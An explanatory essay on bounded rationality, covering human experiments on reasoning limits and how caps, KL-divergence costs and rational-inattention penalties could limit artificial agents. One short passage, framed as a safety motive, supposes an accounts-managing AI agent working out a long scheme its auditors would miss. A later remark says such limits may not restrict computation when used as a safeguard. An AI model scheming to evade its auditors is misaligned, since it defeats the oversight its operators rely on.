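# Using studies of human decision-making to set limits on the reasoning of artificial agents

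## What is bounded rationality, and why give an artificial agent human limits?

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory, information or computation. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an account that suits agents with limited cognitive resources. Psychologists and economists have since measured some of these limits in experiments, such as how many steps ahead people reason about an opponent. An engineer could use these measurements to set the limits of an artificial agent, a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, though this might not work even if Simon was right about people.

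### Choosing a flat in a week

Suppose a woman moves to a new city and has seven days to rent a flat. She views one flat a day, starting on Monday, and each landlord wants a yes or no the same evening. If she has taken nothing by Sunday, she takes Sunday's flat.

We need three terms to describe what a perfectly rational person would do here. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. Hers runs from 0 for an unbearable flat to 100 for an ideal one. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes with the chance of each, and the chances add up to one. Suppose that every score between 0 and 100 is equally likely each day, whatever she saw the day before. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Her policy gives the chance that she says yes to each score on each day. A policy can be all or nothing, such as "yes to anything above 70".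 Real people's policies tend to be less consistent, and the same person may accept a 72 on one Tuesday and turn it down on another.

To maximise expected utility is to choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the notation that Simon used in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), an action *a* leads to an outcome *s* with probability P_a(s), the outcome is worth V(s), and the maximiser picks the action for which

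Σ_s P_a(s) · V(s)

is largest. For the flat-hunter the calculation runs backwards. Sunday's flat is worth 50 on average, so on Saturday she should accept anything above 50. That makes arriving at Saturday empty-handed worth 62.5, because half the time she accepts a flat that averages 75 and half the time she falls back on Sunday's 50. Friday's threshold is therefore 62.5. Carrying on in this way gives a threshold of 80 for Monday, and the whole policy earns her 82 on average.

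Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. Suppose she counts 75 as good enough and takes the first flat that reaches it, or Sunday's if none does. She then averages just under 81, about one point less than with the backward calculation, but she needs neither that calculation nor the distribution. The level she chooses matters, though. With a level of 95 she would average less than 63, because in nearly three weeks out of four she would have to take whatever turned up on Sunday.

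### Simon's argument

Simon worked through the reverse of this problem, in which the owner of a house receives offers one after another. He derived the same backward rule, that the lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals what they can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day. But he pointed out that to compute this price, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. Simon thought that people find this good enough in a wide range of practical circumstances.

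Simon's general case rests on how much the classical theory assumes. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he listed its requirements: a person must know all the alternatives, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how she will value those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one scale. His 1955 paper had already claimed that there was no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when facing choices of any complexity. In chess, he estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

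One way to keep maximising is to include the cost of searching in the utility. The economist George Stigler did this in 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as still commonplace in economics. Simon objected that this makes the problem harder, since the searcher must now also estimate the cost and benefit of further search. For a machine, the designer can often measure what a second of computation costs, but the benefit of that second is still as hard to estimate.

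Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, as the encyclopedia article *Bounded rationality* describes. One blade is the limits of the mind and the other is the structure of the environment, and explaining behaviour requires both. He made a related point about an ant, whose path looks complicated mostly because the ground is. *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's models of cognition, adds that the limits of the mind still matter because the mind's architecture stays the same across environments and constrains how an organism adapts to them.

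Suppose the flat-hunter moves to a city where no flat scores above 60. If she keeps her aspiration level at 75, she rejects every flat until Sunday, takes that day's flat and averages 30, while the best policy would average about 49. Simon expected aspiration levels to adjust, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. The 75 that an observer might have recorded in the first city therefore depended partly on that city's housing market, and an engineer who used it as a human limit in a program would be building in some of the market's effect.

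### Limits an agent has and limits somebody gives it

In 1955, Simon suggested that a survey of possible definitions of rationality might help designers improve computers in the kinds of intelligence where they then performed poorly. Restricting a capable machine to human limits has a different aim.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) applies Simon's vocabulary to current AI agents because real agents, human or artificial, have limited information, computation and time, and so they satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. But nobody chose an AI agent's limits to resemble a person's, and there is little reason to expect that they would. For example, a program might compare ten thousand listings in a second and still use up its budget for paid online services by noon.

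An agent can also contain a model of humans with limited rationality. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for an AI system, called the robot, that is meant to preserve people's power to reach their goals. To estimate that power, the robot needs to predict how a person would act for each goal she might have, and the prediction can include human error. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while someone who would blunder on the way to most of them has less. These human limits are part of the robot's model of people and do not restrict its own planning. The robot's own policy maximises the objective only "softly", making better actions more probable but not certain, and a separate parameter in its decision rule controls how softly.

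The remaining kind of limit is one that a designer deliberately imposes on the agent itself, although the hardware would allow more. Its value is harder to choose than the others. Engineering and money determine how much memory a machine has, and in a model of people the best value is the one that predicts people most accurately. An imposed limit has no comparable standard, so somebody has to decide how much less the agent will do than it could.

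The limit can be a hard cap, such as a maximum number of planning steps, or a processing cost, which is subtracted from the agent's utility as it reasons, so that it reasons only as long as the benefit outweighs the deduction. Foster similarly distinguishes resource limits from resource budgets. An operating system enforces a limit such as "at most 1 GB of memory" whatever the program is trying to do, whereas an agent with a budget can reasonably use more resources on a goal that is worth more.

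### Why hold a program back?

One reason to give an artificial agent human limits is to simulate people. A program that stands in for a person in a study of a new policy is of little use if it reasons in ways that people don't. In *The Doubly-Bounded Rationality of an Artificial Agent*, Sotnik (2019) tested learning agents in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism, an experiment in which each participant decides how much to put into a common pot. An earlier test had covered only the agents' behaviour, so Sotnik examined the decision-making behind it. He found that an agent's ability to reproduce what people did was not a reliable sign that it could represent how they decided. This matters most when a simulation is used to predict what people would do under untried rules.

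Fair competition is another reason to give an agent human limits. A program can beat people at a fast video game by clicking faster than any human can, which shows little about its strategy. A cap on actions per minute removes some of that advantage, but clicking speed is only one difference between a program and a human player. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on video games, treats biological constraints as one foundation of human-like play, along with psychological and social ones.

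People also need to be able to predict the agents they deal with. Foster notes that people who build an online service for human customers may assume that requests will arrive at human speed, with a human awareness of context and for human purposes. An agent can violate all three assumptions at once, and a cap on how often it sends requests would restore only the assumption about speed.

The last reason is safety. If an agent that manages a company's accounts could plan only as far ahead as its auditors can, it might find it harder to work out a long scheme that they would miss. This is roughly the reasoning behind proposals to make AI safer by giving it human limits.

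These purposes call for different limits, even when the limits are based on the same experiment. A simulation has to reproduce people's mistakes, and the variation between people matters as much as the average. A fair game opponent needs roughly human perception and motor control, but it probably doesn't need to make as many mistakes as people do. An agent meant to be predictable should act as observers expect, which can differ from how people behave. A safety limit has to hold even when the agent performs at its best, so the human average is nearly useless for setting one. A limit that suits a game opponent may therefore not work as a safeguard.

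### From a measurement to a limit

Suppose a city's housing office wants simulated renters that search for housing as people do. Turning experimental findings into a working limit on their reasoning takes five steps, and each can go wrong independently.

1. Measure a human limit. Researchers have several hundred people play the seven-day search and record how often they say yes, for each day and each score.
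2. Express it formally. One modeller writes the record down as a fixed aspiration level, another as a level that sinks as the week goes on, and a third as a cost for every further evening of searching. All of these may fit the record about equally well.
3. Choose a value. Perhaps the median person stops at 75 and the fussiest tenth hold out for 88. The office has to pick one level or spread its simulated renters over the range.
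4. Impose it. Programmers write the threshold into the code. If the program can also read the whole week's listings before Monday, the threshold no longer holds it to anything like a human search.
5. Check the result. The office compares the program's policy with a human baseline, which is a policy estimated from human behaviour, using weeks that played no part in the measuring.

The office moves from description to prescription when it goes from measuring to choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, psychology describes how pupils calculate, and a good curriculum depends on both. Similarly, a record of how people look for flats does not determine how a program should look for them until somebody has said what the program is for.

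A designer's claim that a limit comes from human data can also be stronger or weaker. The data may support only the form of the limit. For example, an experiment might show that people stop at a threshold rather than rank everything they have seen. That would justify building a threshold into the program, but not setting it at 75. Data can support a particular value if the people, the task and the model all match the intended use closely enough. More often, perhaps, they support a range, say 65 to 85, and the designer picks a point inside it for convenience. In the weakest case, an engineer sets a cap to limit costs, such as ten listings per search, and only afterwards checks whether the program's choices resemble people's. If they do, the office has some reason to trust the program as a stand-in for renters in that kind of week. But a cap of eight or fifteen might have passed the same check,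 so the resemblance is no reason to think that people themselves stop at ten.

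## What have experiments measured about the limits of human reasoning?

Researchers have measured human limits such as the number of items people can hold in memory, the seconds they need per decision and the steps of reasoning they take about an opponent. In most of the experiments, the researchers observed only what people chose and how long they took, and used a model to infer the limit. Numbers that look ready to copy into a program may therefore depend on the model used.

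### Memory and speed

In the best-known estimate of short-term memory's limits, the American psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. Each item is a chunk, which is anything a person has learned to treat as a single unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk for someone who knows the agency and three for someone who doesn't. So giving a program four memory slots isn't enough to limit it as a person is limited, because the designer still has to decide what fits in a slot. If a slot can hold a whole document, the cap hardly restricts the program.

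Hick's law, named after the British psychologist William Edmund Hick, concerns speed. It states that response time rises with the information in the choice:

T = a + b · H

Here H is the information in bits, *a* is the time a person needs to see the signal and move, and *b* is the extra time for each bit. In the typical task, a light comes on and the person presses the matching button. A choice between two equally likely options contains one bit, a choice between four contains two, and a choice between eight contains three. Going from four buttons to eight therefore slows a person down by as much as going from two to four. People in such a task already know the right response to every signal, but they would have to work it out in most problems that an engineer would give an agent.

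### Puzzles against the clock

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) recruited 30 people online and had them work out the answers to logic problems disguised as patterns. Six patches of black and white circles surrounded a central pattern, and the player had to colour three circles in the centre so that every patch matched the central pattern in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked.

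Each player practised on four such puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds. They then did 285 test trials, which lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Players didn't know in advance how long a trial would last, so they couldn't choose a quicker method for the shorter ones.

Suppose a player finds the right colouring in 80% of the long trials and 40% of the short ones. She presumably wants the right answer just as much in both, and only the time differs. To separate the effects of time and preference, Ortega and Stocker assumed that each colouring of a given puzzle has a utility for the player that stays the same however long the trial lasts. They also gave each trial length a resource parameter that stays the same for every puzzle. Any effect of time therefore has to appear in the resource parameter, and any preference among colourings in the utilities.

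The model also needs a default policy, which is what a person would do without further thought. Ortega and Stocker estimated it from how often the player chose each colouring across all the test trials. When the resource parameter is near zero, the model's choices stay close to this default. As the parameter grows, the choices move towards the colouring with the highest utility.

Each doubling of the trial length raised the fitted resource parameter by about the same amount. When time was short, people relied more on habit. They favoured the colouring that had most often been correct, as well as the all-black and all-white colourings.

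The model's choice probabilities came very close to the observed ones, with an average KL divergence of 0.035 bits, where zero means the distributions are identical. However, the researchers fitted about 40 adjustable utilities per player to the same choices they used to compute this gap, which makes the close match less impressive. Removing the default policy increased the gap to 0.050 bits, a more informative result that supports the claim that hurried people return to habits instead of choosing at random.

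The resource parameter has no natural unit. If we double every utility and halve every resource parameter, the model predicts the same choices, so Ortega and Stocker had to fix the scale by convention. Their estimates show that a player had more resources at five seconds than at 1.25 seconds, but a single value, such as 2, can't be interpreted by itself.

It is also unclear how much puzzle-solving the experiment measured. The test included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised, the most common puzzle with its colours reversed, and people never learned its answer. Ortega and Stocker suggest that training had taught them to recognise visual features of the four familiar puzzles, and telling those four apart takes less than two bits. They put the information in an arbitrary puzzle of this kind at 72 bits. A direct count, with 12 possible patterns for each of the six patches, gives about 22,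 but both figures are far more than two bits. A limit from this experiment might therefore be better suited to an agent that quickly recognises familiar cases than to one that solves new problems.

### What people drop when they hurry

A single resource parameter measures how much information people process but not which information they ignore. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) studied this in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*. Their 16 participants sorted panels of abstract symbols into two classes within one, three or five seconds, using three groups of symbols as clues. The first clue appeared in 56% of the panels in class 1 and 12% of those in class 2. The second was equally common in both classes and therefore useless. The third appeared in 62% of the panels in class 1 and all of those in class 2, so its absence proved that a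 panel belonged to class 1.

Someone who used the clues perfectly would have been right 80% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time with a five-second deadline, 62% with three seconds and 52% with one. The small difference between three and five seconds could easily be due to chance. Participants given five seconds took only about 2.3 seconds on average, so the longest deadline probably constrained them very little.

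Participants used both the first and third clues when they had more time, but with one second their choices depended almost entirely on the first. That was sensible, since the published frequencies imply that the first clue alone would give 72% correct answers and the third alone 69%. But participants answered only 52% correctly, so they can't have been applying a one-clue rule reliably. Some of their errors must have come from acting too fast to see the clue, or from noise in their choices.

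Lindig-León and colleagues first fitted a model with a single limit on the information that passes from the panel to the choice. When they tightened the limit, the model used all the clues less, rather than concentrating on the first as people did. A model with a separate channel for each clue reproduced that concentration and predicted choices somewhat better (p = 0.028). Although both models limit the same resource, an engineer who copied the single limit into an agent would get one that uses every clue less under pressure, while people became more selective.

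### Guessing what others will guess

In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33. If she thinks they will all reason this way, she guesses two thirds of 33, which is 22. Further steps give 15, 10 and 7, and after ten steps the guess is below 1. The guesses approach 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which nobody could do better by changing their own guess.

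Level-k reasoning means reasoning a fixed number of steps about what others will do. In the game, a guess of 33 corresponds to one step and 22 to two. The game is attractive for measurement because an experimenter can infer the number of steps from a single guess, at least if the player started from 50.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with a multiplier of two thirds in four classroom sessions with 67 people, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. She ran further sessions with multipliers of one half and four thirds. In the first round with two thirds, the average guess was about 37, and the session medians lay between 28 and 35. Nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few between them, and no more than a tenth matched three or more steps of reasoning. About 10% of players guessed above 67, which is never better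 than guessing 67, because the highest possible average is 100 and two thirds of that is about 67.

The best guess in those sessions would have been about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost to one who reasoned only two steps. A clever player who expects others to stop early will stop early too, and her guess will look the same as that of someone who can't reason any further. A guess in this game therefore reflects both a player's reasoning and her opinion of the other players.

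Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In one session the median fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel found that guesses fell mostly because people started from a lower number each round, not because they reasoned more deeply. When she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth throughout. An engineer who counted steps from 50 in the fourth round would greatly overestimate how deeply people reason.

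*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) models a population of players who take different numbers of reasoning steps. Players who take no steps choose at random. Every other player assumes that everyone else takes fewer steps, and knows the relative proportions of players at each lower step. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution, which is determined by its average. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

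The number of steps means something slightly different in Nagel's model than in that of Camerer and colleagues. In Nagel's, a player who takes two steps assumes that everybody else takes one, and guesses 22. In the model of Camerer and colleagues, with an average of 1.5 steps, the same player believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% take one step. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses about 27. A cap of "two steps" would therefore produce different agents depending on which model the designer meant.

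Across 24 sets of data from guessing games, estimates of the average number of steps of reasoning had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The introduction to Camerer and colleagues' paper swaps the two, but the individual estimates confirm this order.) In 60 other games, the median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Camerer and colleagues concluded that an average of 1.5 steps would give reliable predictions in many new games. The estimates vary widely between groups, as these from guessing games with an equilibrium of 0 show.

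| Group | Players | Average guess | Estimated average steps (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community college students, in groups of three | 24 | 47.5 | 0.1 (0.1–0.8) |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 (0.3–1.8) |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 (0.6–1.7) |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Economists with doctorates | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 (1.4–3.5) |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 (2.0–3.7) |
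| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 (2.8–4.7) |

An estimate of 1.5 steps of reasoning is a reasonable summary for predicting how a mixed population will behave. It is a much weaker description of how far people can reason, since game theorists have the same kind of brain as chief executives and differ mainly in having seen such problems before. Camerer and colleagues treat this as a sign that training makes each step easier. Whether one person's level carries over from game to game is a separate question.

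### Planning depth

In a game such as chess, a player must also think about her own later moves. Planning depth is the number of moves ahead she considers. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied planning depth by fitting a model of search to people's moves in a board game.

It is hard to estimate how many moves ahead a player looks without a model of how she plans, because most moves are compatible with many depths. A player who captures an undefended piece may have looked one move ahead or six. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only in positions where a deeper search would lead to a different move, and even then they have to assume how the player judges the position where her search ends. If the assumed judgement is too crude, good moves that came from experience may look like the result of deep planning.

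### When people stop searching

In Simon's theory, the flat-hunter stops at the first option that is good enough. The German economist Reinhard Selten extended this rule to decisions with several goals in aspiration adaptation theory, which he first developed with Heinz Sauermann in the early 1960s. The theory describes a person who can't put her goals on one scale, so she ranks them by urgency and sets an aspiration level for each. She works on the most urgent goal until she reaches its level, then turns to the next. If she can't reach all the levels, she lowers one of them. A family looking for a house might give up a bedroom to stay near a school, without calculating how many kilometres a bedroom is worth.

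Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, tested whether people put this kind of reasoning into programs. They asked computer science students to write agents for two problems and counted the agents' performance toward the course grade. In one problem, the agent shops for a television. Prices across stores average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit costs 15. Unlike the flat-hunter, the shopper can go back to an earlier store.

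The best rule is to keep looking until a price is 789 or lower, then buy. At 789, one more visit would save 15 on average, which is exactly what the visit costs. The number of stores already visited doesn't matter, because another visit always costs the same and offers the same chances.

Most of the 41 programs took the number of visits into account. A typical one bought immediately if the price was below some level, but after a fixed number of stores it bought the cheapest television it had found. Five judges, one of them an author of the paper, classified the programs and on average found 29 of the 41 consistent with the theory. The average program paid about 830 in total, about 5% more than the 790 or so paid under the best rule.

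In the other, harder problem, an agent ran a monopoly and set the price and quality of its product over 50 periods. None of the 57 programs for it used the optimal method. The judges found over 73% of them consistent with the theory, mostly because these programs settled on a price first and then dealt with quality. The average program earned over 30% less than the optimum, although the best came close.

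These results matter for artificial agents because the computer could easily have run the optimal rule for either problem. Rosenfeld and Kraus suggest that the students struggled to turn a verbal description into a mathematical problem and then to solve it. The students' limits carried over into their programs even when they were trying to do as well as possible. For the television problem, 14 students were told to write the best agent they could and 27 were told to imitate their own way of shopping, and the two groups' programs performed about equally well.

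The classification is fairly loose. Selten designed his theory for goals that a person can't combine into a single measure, but both problems had one clear measure of success. Rosenfeld and Kraus present applying the theory to such problems as a generalisation of it. But a shopper with a price threshold and a maximum number of visits could also have been guarding against bad luck, without any notion of urgency or retreat. In the monopoly problem, few programs retreated.

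Their study of negotiation shows that matching behaviour is limited evidence of how a decision was made. When people bargained over a job contract with six issues, they typically raised their demands on one or two issues per offer and lowered them on one or two, much as the theory predicts. Two existing negotiation programs did the same, although their designers had based them on mathematical models that were not derived from the theory. Sotnik also found, with his learning agents, that different ways of deciding can produce similar behaviour.

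### Ability, effort and motivation

When a person stops reasoning, an experimenter can't tell directly whether the person was unable to continue or saw no reason to. In one version of the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues compared games that paid $4 per round with games that paid $1, and the estimated number of reasoning steps was about twice as high with the larger payment. This suggests that motivation can matter, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Camerer and colleagues also report that players sometimes reason further when they are asked to state what they expect others to do. Being asked a question doesn't improve a player's memory, so these players must have been able to reason further without the question than they did.

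Measurements of speed can also reflect a person's choices rather than her limits. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) describes evidence that people can change their decision threshold, the amount of evidence they want before they answer, when an experimenter asks them to. A person who answers in half a second may therefore be fast, or she may be willing to make more mistakes. The paper also gives the example of an exam, in which every minute spent on one question leaves less time for the others. A student who spends two minutes on a question that needs ten may be saving time for a question worth more marks.

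*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) found that players of timed games spent less time on a move when they had less time left, and relatively more when they were in better positions. A human speed limit based on the average time per move would therefore depend on the length of the games and on how well the players were doing.

Most of these effects lead experiments to underestimate how many steps people can reason. Someone who reasons two steps for a small prize might manage four for a larger one. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people normally do than of the most they could do. That may be enough for a designer who wants to simulate ordinary behaviour, provided the simulated people are about as skilled as the participants and have similar reasons to think hard.

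Researchers can sometimes check an inferred limit on reasoning by separately measuring the resource involved, such as memory. Camerer and colleagues cite an experiment by Devetag and Warglien (2003), who compared how many digits people could remember from a long string with how well they reasoned strategically. People with longer memory spans were somewhat more likely to rule out options that a rational opponent would never choose. The correlation was modest, so a program with a human-sized memory wouldn't necessarily stop reasoning where people do.

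## How does a measured limit become a mathematical constraint on an agent?

A designer can hold a program to a measured limit by capping its reasoning or by penalising it for processing. The two methods often lead to the same behaviour, but they can differ when the stakes change. Most mathematical models in this area measure reasoning by how far it moves an agent from its default policy. The resource parameter that Ortega and Stocker fitted to data from people solving puzzles under time pressure is based on this measure, so a designer could in principle put a value estimated from people directly into an agent's objective.

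### Caps and prices

Suppose a chess program earns 10 points on average if it plans one move ahead, 16 if it plans two, 19 if it plans three and 20 if it plans four. With a cap of two moves, it plans two and earns 16. A penalty of 4 points per move planned leads to the same depth, because the four depths then score 6, 8, 7 and 4. Any penalty between 3 and 6 points would work, since the second move adds 6 points and the third adds only 3.

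Every penalty on processing corresponds to some cap. Suppose the best plan under a given penalty uses K units of processing. If another plan earned a higher reward with K units or fewer, its penalty would be no larger, so it would still score higher after the penalty was subtracted. That would contradict the assumption that the first plan is best, so the first plan is also the best one under a cap of K.

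A per-unit penalty can match a given cap only if returns diminish. If the program earned 10, 11 and 20 points at depths of one, two and three moves, the penalty per move would have to be below 1 for it to prefer two moves to one, and above 9 for it to prefer two to three. No penalty meets both conditions, so only a cap can hold the program to two moves. When returns do diminish, the matching penalty is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the extra utility per unit that a slightly looser cap would allow.

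*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* illustrates the cap with an author who improves an article until a deadline. Its other example is a student who does the least work needed to pass, and so minimises cost for a required utility. A single weight on the cost can reproduce either person's behaviour.

### A price on information

Search effort in chess can naturally be measured in moves ahead, but that unit can't be compared with visits to a television shop. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) looked for a measure of effort that would apply to any decision. They modelled deliberation as a random search, in which the agent draws options until one falls inside a target set. If the target makes up one eighth of the options, the agent needs eight draws on average.

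They then required that the cost depend only on the target's share of the options, that smaller targets cost more, and that the costs of successive narrowings add up. Only a logarithm meets all three requirements. Narrowing the options to one eighth costs 3 bits, and narrowing what remains to one eighth costs another 3. Going directly to one sixty-fourth costs the same 6 bits and takes 64 draws on average. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws, so a penalty per bit is very different from a penalty per second of search.

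An agent usually doesn't settle on one option with certainty. It starts with a default policy *q* and ends with a policy *p* that makes some actions more likely. When Ortega and colleagues applied the logarithmic cost to this change, they obtained the average cost of the individual choices plus a term proportional to the KL divergence of *p* from *q*. They defined an action's utility as the negative of its individual cost, up to a constant. The agent then maximises

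Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log[p(a)/q(a)]

where the first sum is expected utility, the second is the KL divergence, and β is the rationality parameter. (Ortega and colleagues write it α.)

Defining utility this way makes sense for an observer who infers what an agent wants from what it tends to choose. But a designer who starts with known utilities, such as prize money, assumes the KL cost rather than deriving it. Other arguments support the cost. An earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), based it on thermodynamics, because any real decision-maker is a physical system that processes information physically. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* shows that only costs proportional to KL divergence stay the same however the agent divides a decision into stages.

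To solve for the best policy, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the optimum this can't raise the total, so every action must have the same marginal value, U(a) − (1/β)(log[p(a)/q(a)] + 1). Rearranging gives

p(a) = q(a) · e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent's probability for each action is proportional to the default probability times e^(βU). Researchers also use this objective to describe people. For example, *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time* applies it to people's estimates of quantities, with estimation error in place of utility.

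### Three actions

Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 3, 2 and 0, and its default policy is to choose each a third of the time.

| β | Best action (3) | Second (2) | Worst (0) | Average utility | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 2.95 | 1.31 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.58 |

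With β = 1, the weights e³, e² and e⁰ are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. The policy uses 0.56 bits of information, or 0.385 nats, the unit the formula needs because it uses natural logarithms. Deducting this from the expected reward gives the policy a value of 2.635 − 0.385 = 2.25. Always choosing the best action would have a lower value, 3 − 1.10 = 1.90, because the larger deduction for information outweighs the gain in reward.

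In this example, each additional bit of information adds less utility than the last, so every cap below 1.58 bits has a matching penalty per unit of information that leads to the same choices. An agent with a cap of 0.56 bits would choose exactly as the agent with β = 1 does, where the penalty is 1 unit of utility per nat. At β = 3, the penalty is a third of a unit per nat.

If the stakes double, so that the actions are worth 6, 4 and 0, the capped agent keeps the same probabilities because it was already using its whole allowance. The agent whose reward falls by 1 for each nat it uses now gains by processing more, so it uses 1.04 bits and chooses the best action 88% of the time. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the economists Matějka and McKay make the same point about their model, where processing information also lowers the payoff and the decision-maker attends more closely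 when more is at stake.

The human evidence doesn't settle whether an engineer should model a limit as a fixed cap or as a penalty weighed against rewards. Short-term memory looks more like a cap, while the guessing-game players who seemed to reason further for larger prizes behaved more as if they faced a penalty. In a single experiment with fixed payments, the two may be impossible to tell apart.

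The default policy matters as much as β. Suppose the agent's default, formed by habit, is to choose the worst action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With β = 1 it still chooses the worst action 23% of the time, even though it uses 1.22 bits, more than twice as many as before. If the default gives an action zero probability, the agent will never choose it, whatever β is.

### Does the agent have to calculate the price?

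Like Simon, who objected to including search costs in the utility, Ortega and colleagues object to agents that reason about their own reasoning. Weighing the resources used by thinking takes more thought, which the agent would also have to weigh, and so on without end. In their account, the agent instead runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee, and an outside observer can describe the result as if the agent had balanced utility against the resources used.

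They also give a procedure that produces the right probabilities. The agent draws an action from its default policy and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the three-action example with β = 1, the agent always accepts the best action, accepts the second-best 37% of the time, and accepts the worst 5% of the time. It needs about 2.1 draws on average, compared with about 2.9 when β = 3.

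This is a form of satisficing in which chance partly determines what counts as good enough. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options exist, so the procedure can work with a million options as well as with three. But the agent has to know U*. Simon's house seller, who has little idea what the best offer will be, would have to guess it.

An engineer can also ignore the procedure. A fast program could evaluate every option exactly, compute the probabilities from the formula and sample an action from them. Its choices would be those of an agent with 0.56 bits, even though it had already worked out the best action. The KL cost restricts how far the policy departs from the default, but not how much computation produces the policy, which matters if somebody wants to use the limit as a safeguard.

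### Paying for information about the world

The economist Christopher Sims applied a similar idea to what people know about their surroundings. In his theory of rational inattention, a person could find out almost anything but has limited capacity to take it in, so she chooses what to focus on. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel with finite capacity. Matějka and McKay replace this hard cap with a penalty, λ, for each unit by which the person reduces her uncertainty. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions, the total penalty is proportional to the expected number of questions.

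Matějka and McKay use the example of a traveller choosing between a train and a bus. In a simple version, the train is worth 0.5 for certain, and the bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal chances. Suppose each nat of information she acquires reduces her payoff by 0.5. Her best strategy is to check the timetable carelessly, acquiring only 0.16 bits. She then takes the bus 73% of the time when it is fast and 27% when it is slow.

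If the train were worth 0.9, she would take it every time without checking, because even perfect information would raise her average payoff by only 0.05. A traveller with a fixed capacity and no penalty for using it would still check, because checking wouldn't reduce her payoff.

The choice probabilities have the same form as in the KL formula, with β equal to 1/λ. But the default policy is now how often the person chooses each action, averaged across all situations, and she optimises it too. The penalty becomes the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much an observer could learn about her situation from her action alone. It is zero if she takes the same action in every situation.

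Choosing the default in this way also keeps duplicate actions from distorting the probabilities. Suppose a programmer splits the second of the three actions above into ten equivalent variants and gives every listed action the same default probability. With β = 1, the chance of the best action falls from 71% to 21%, even though the agent has no new options of substance. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to the standard choice formula in economics in 1960. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive person who knows that two buses are equally fast ignores one of them. A designer who sets the default by hand can avoid the problem by dividing the original action's default probability among its variants.

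The exponential form depends on how these models measure information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that other information costs can lead to other choice rules. A good fit between the exponential formula and human choices therefore supports this cost only to the extent that the other rules fit worse.

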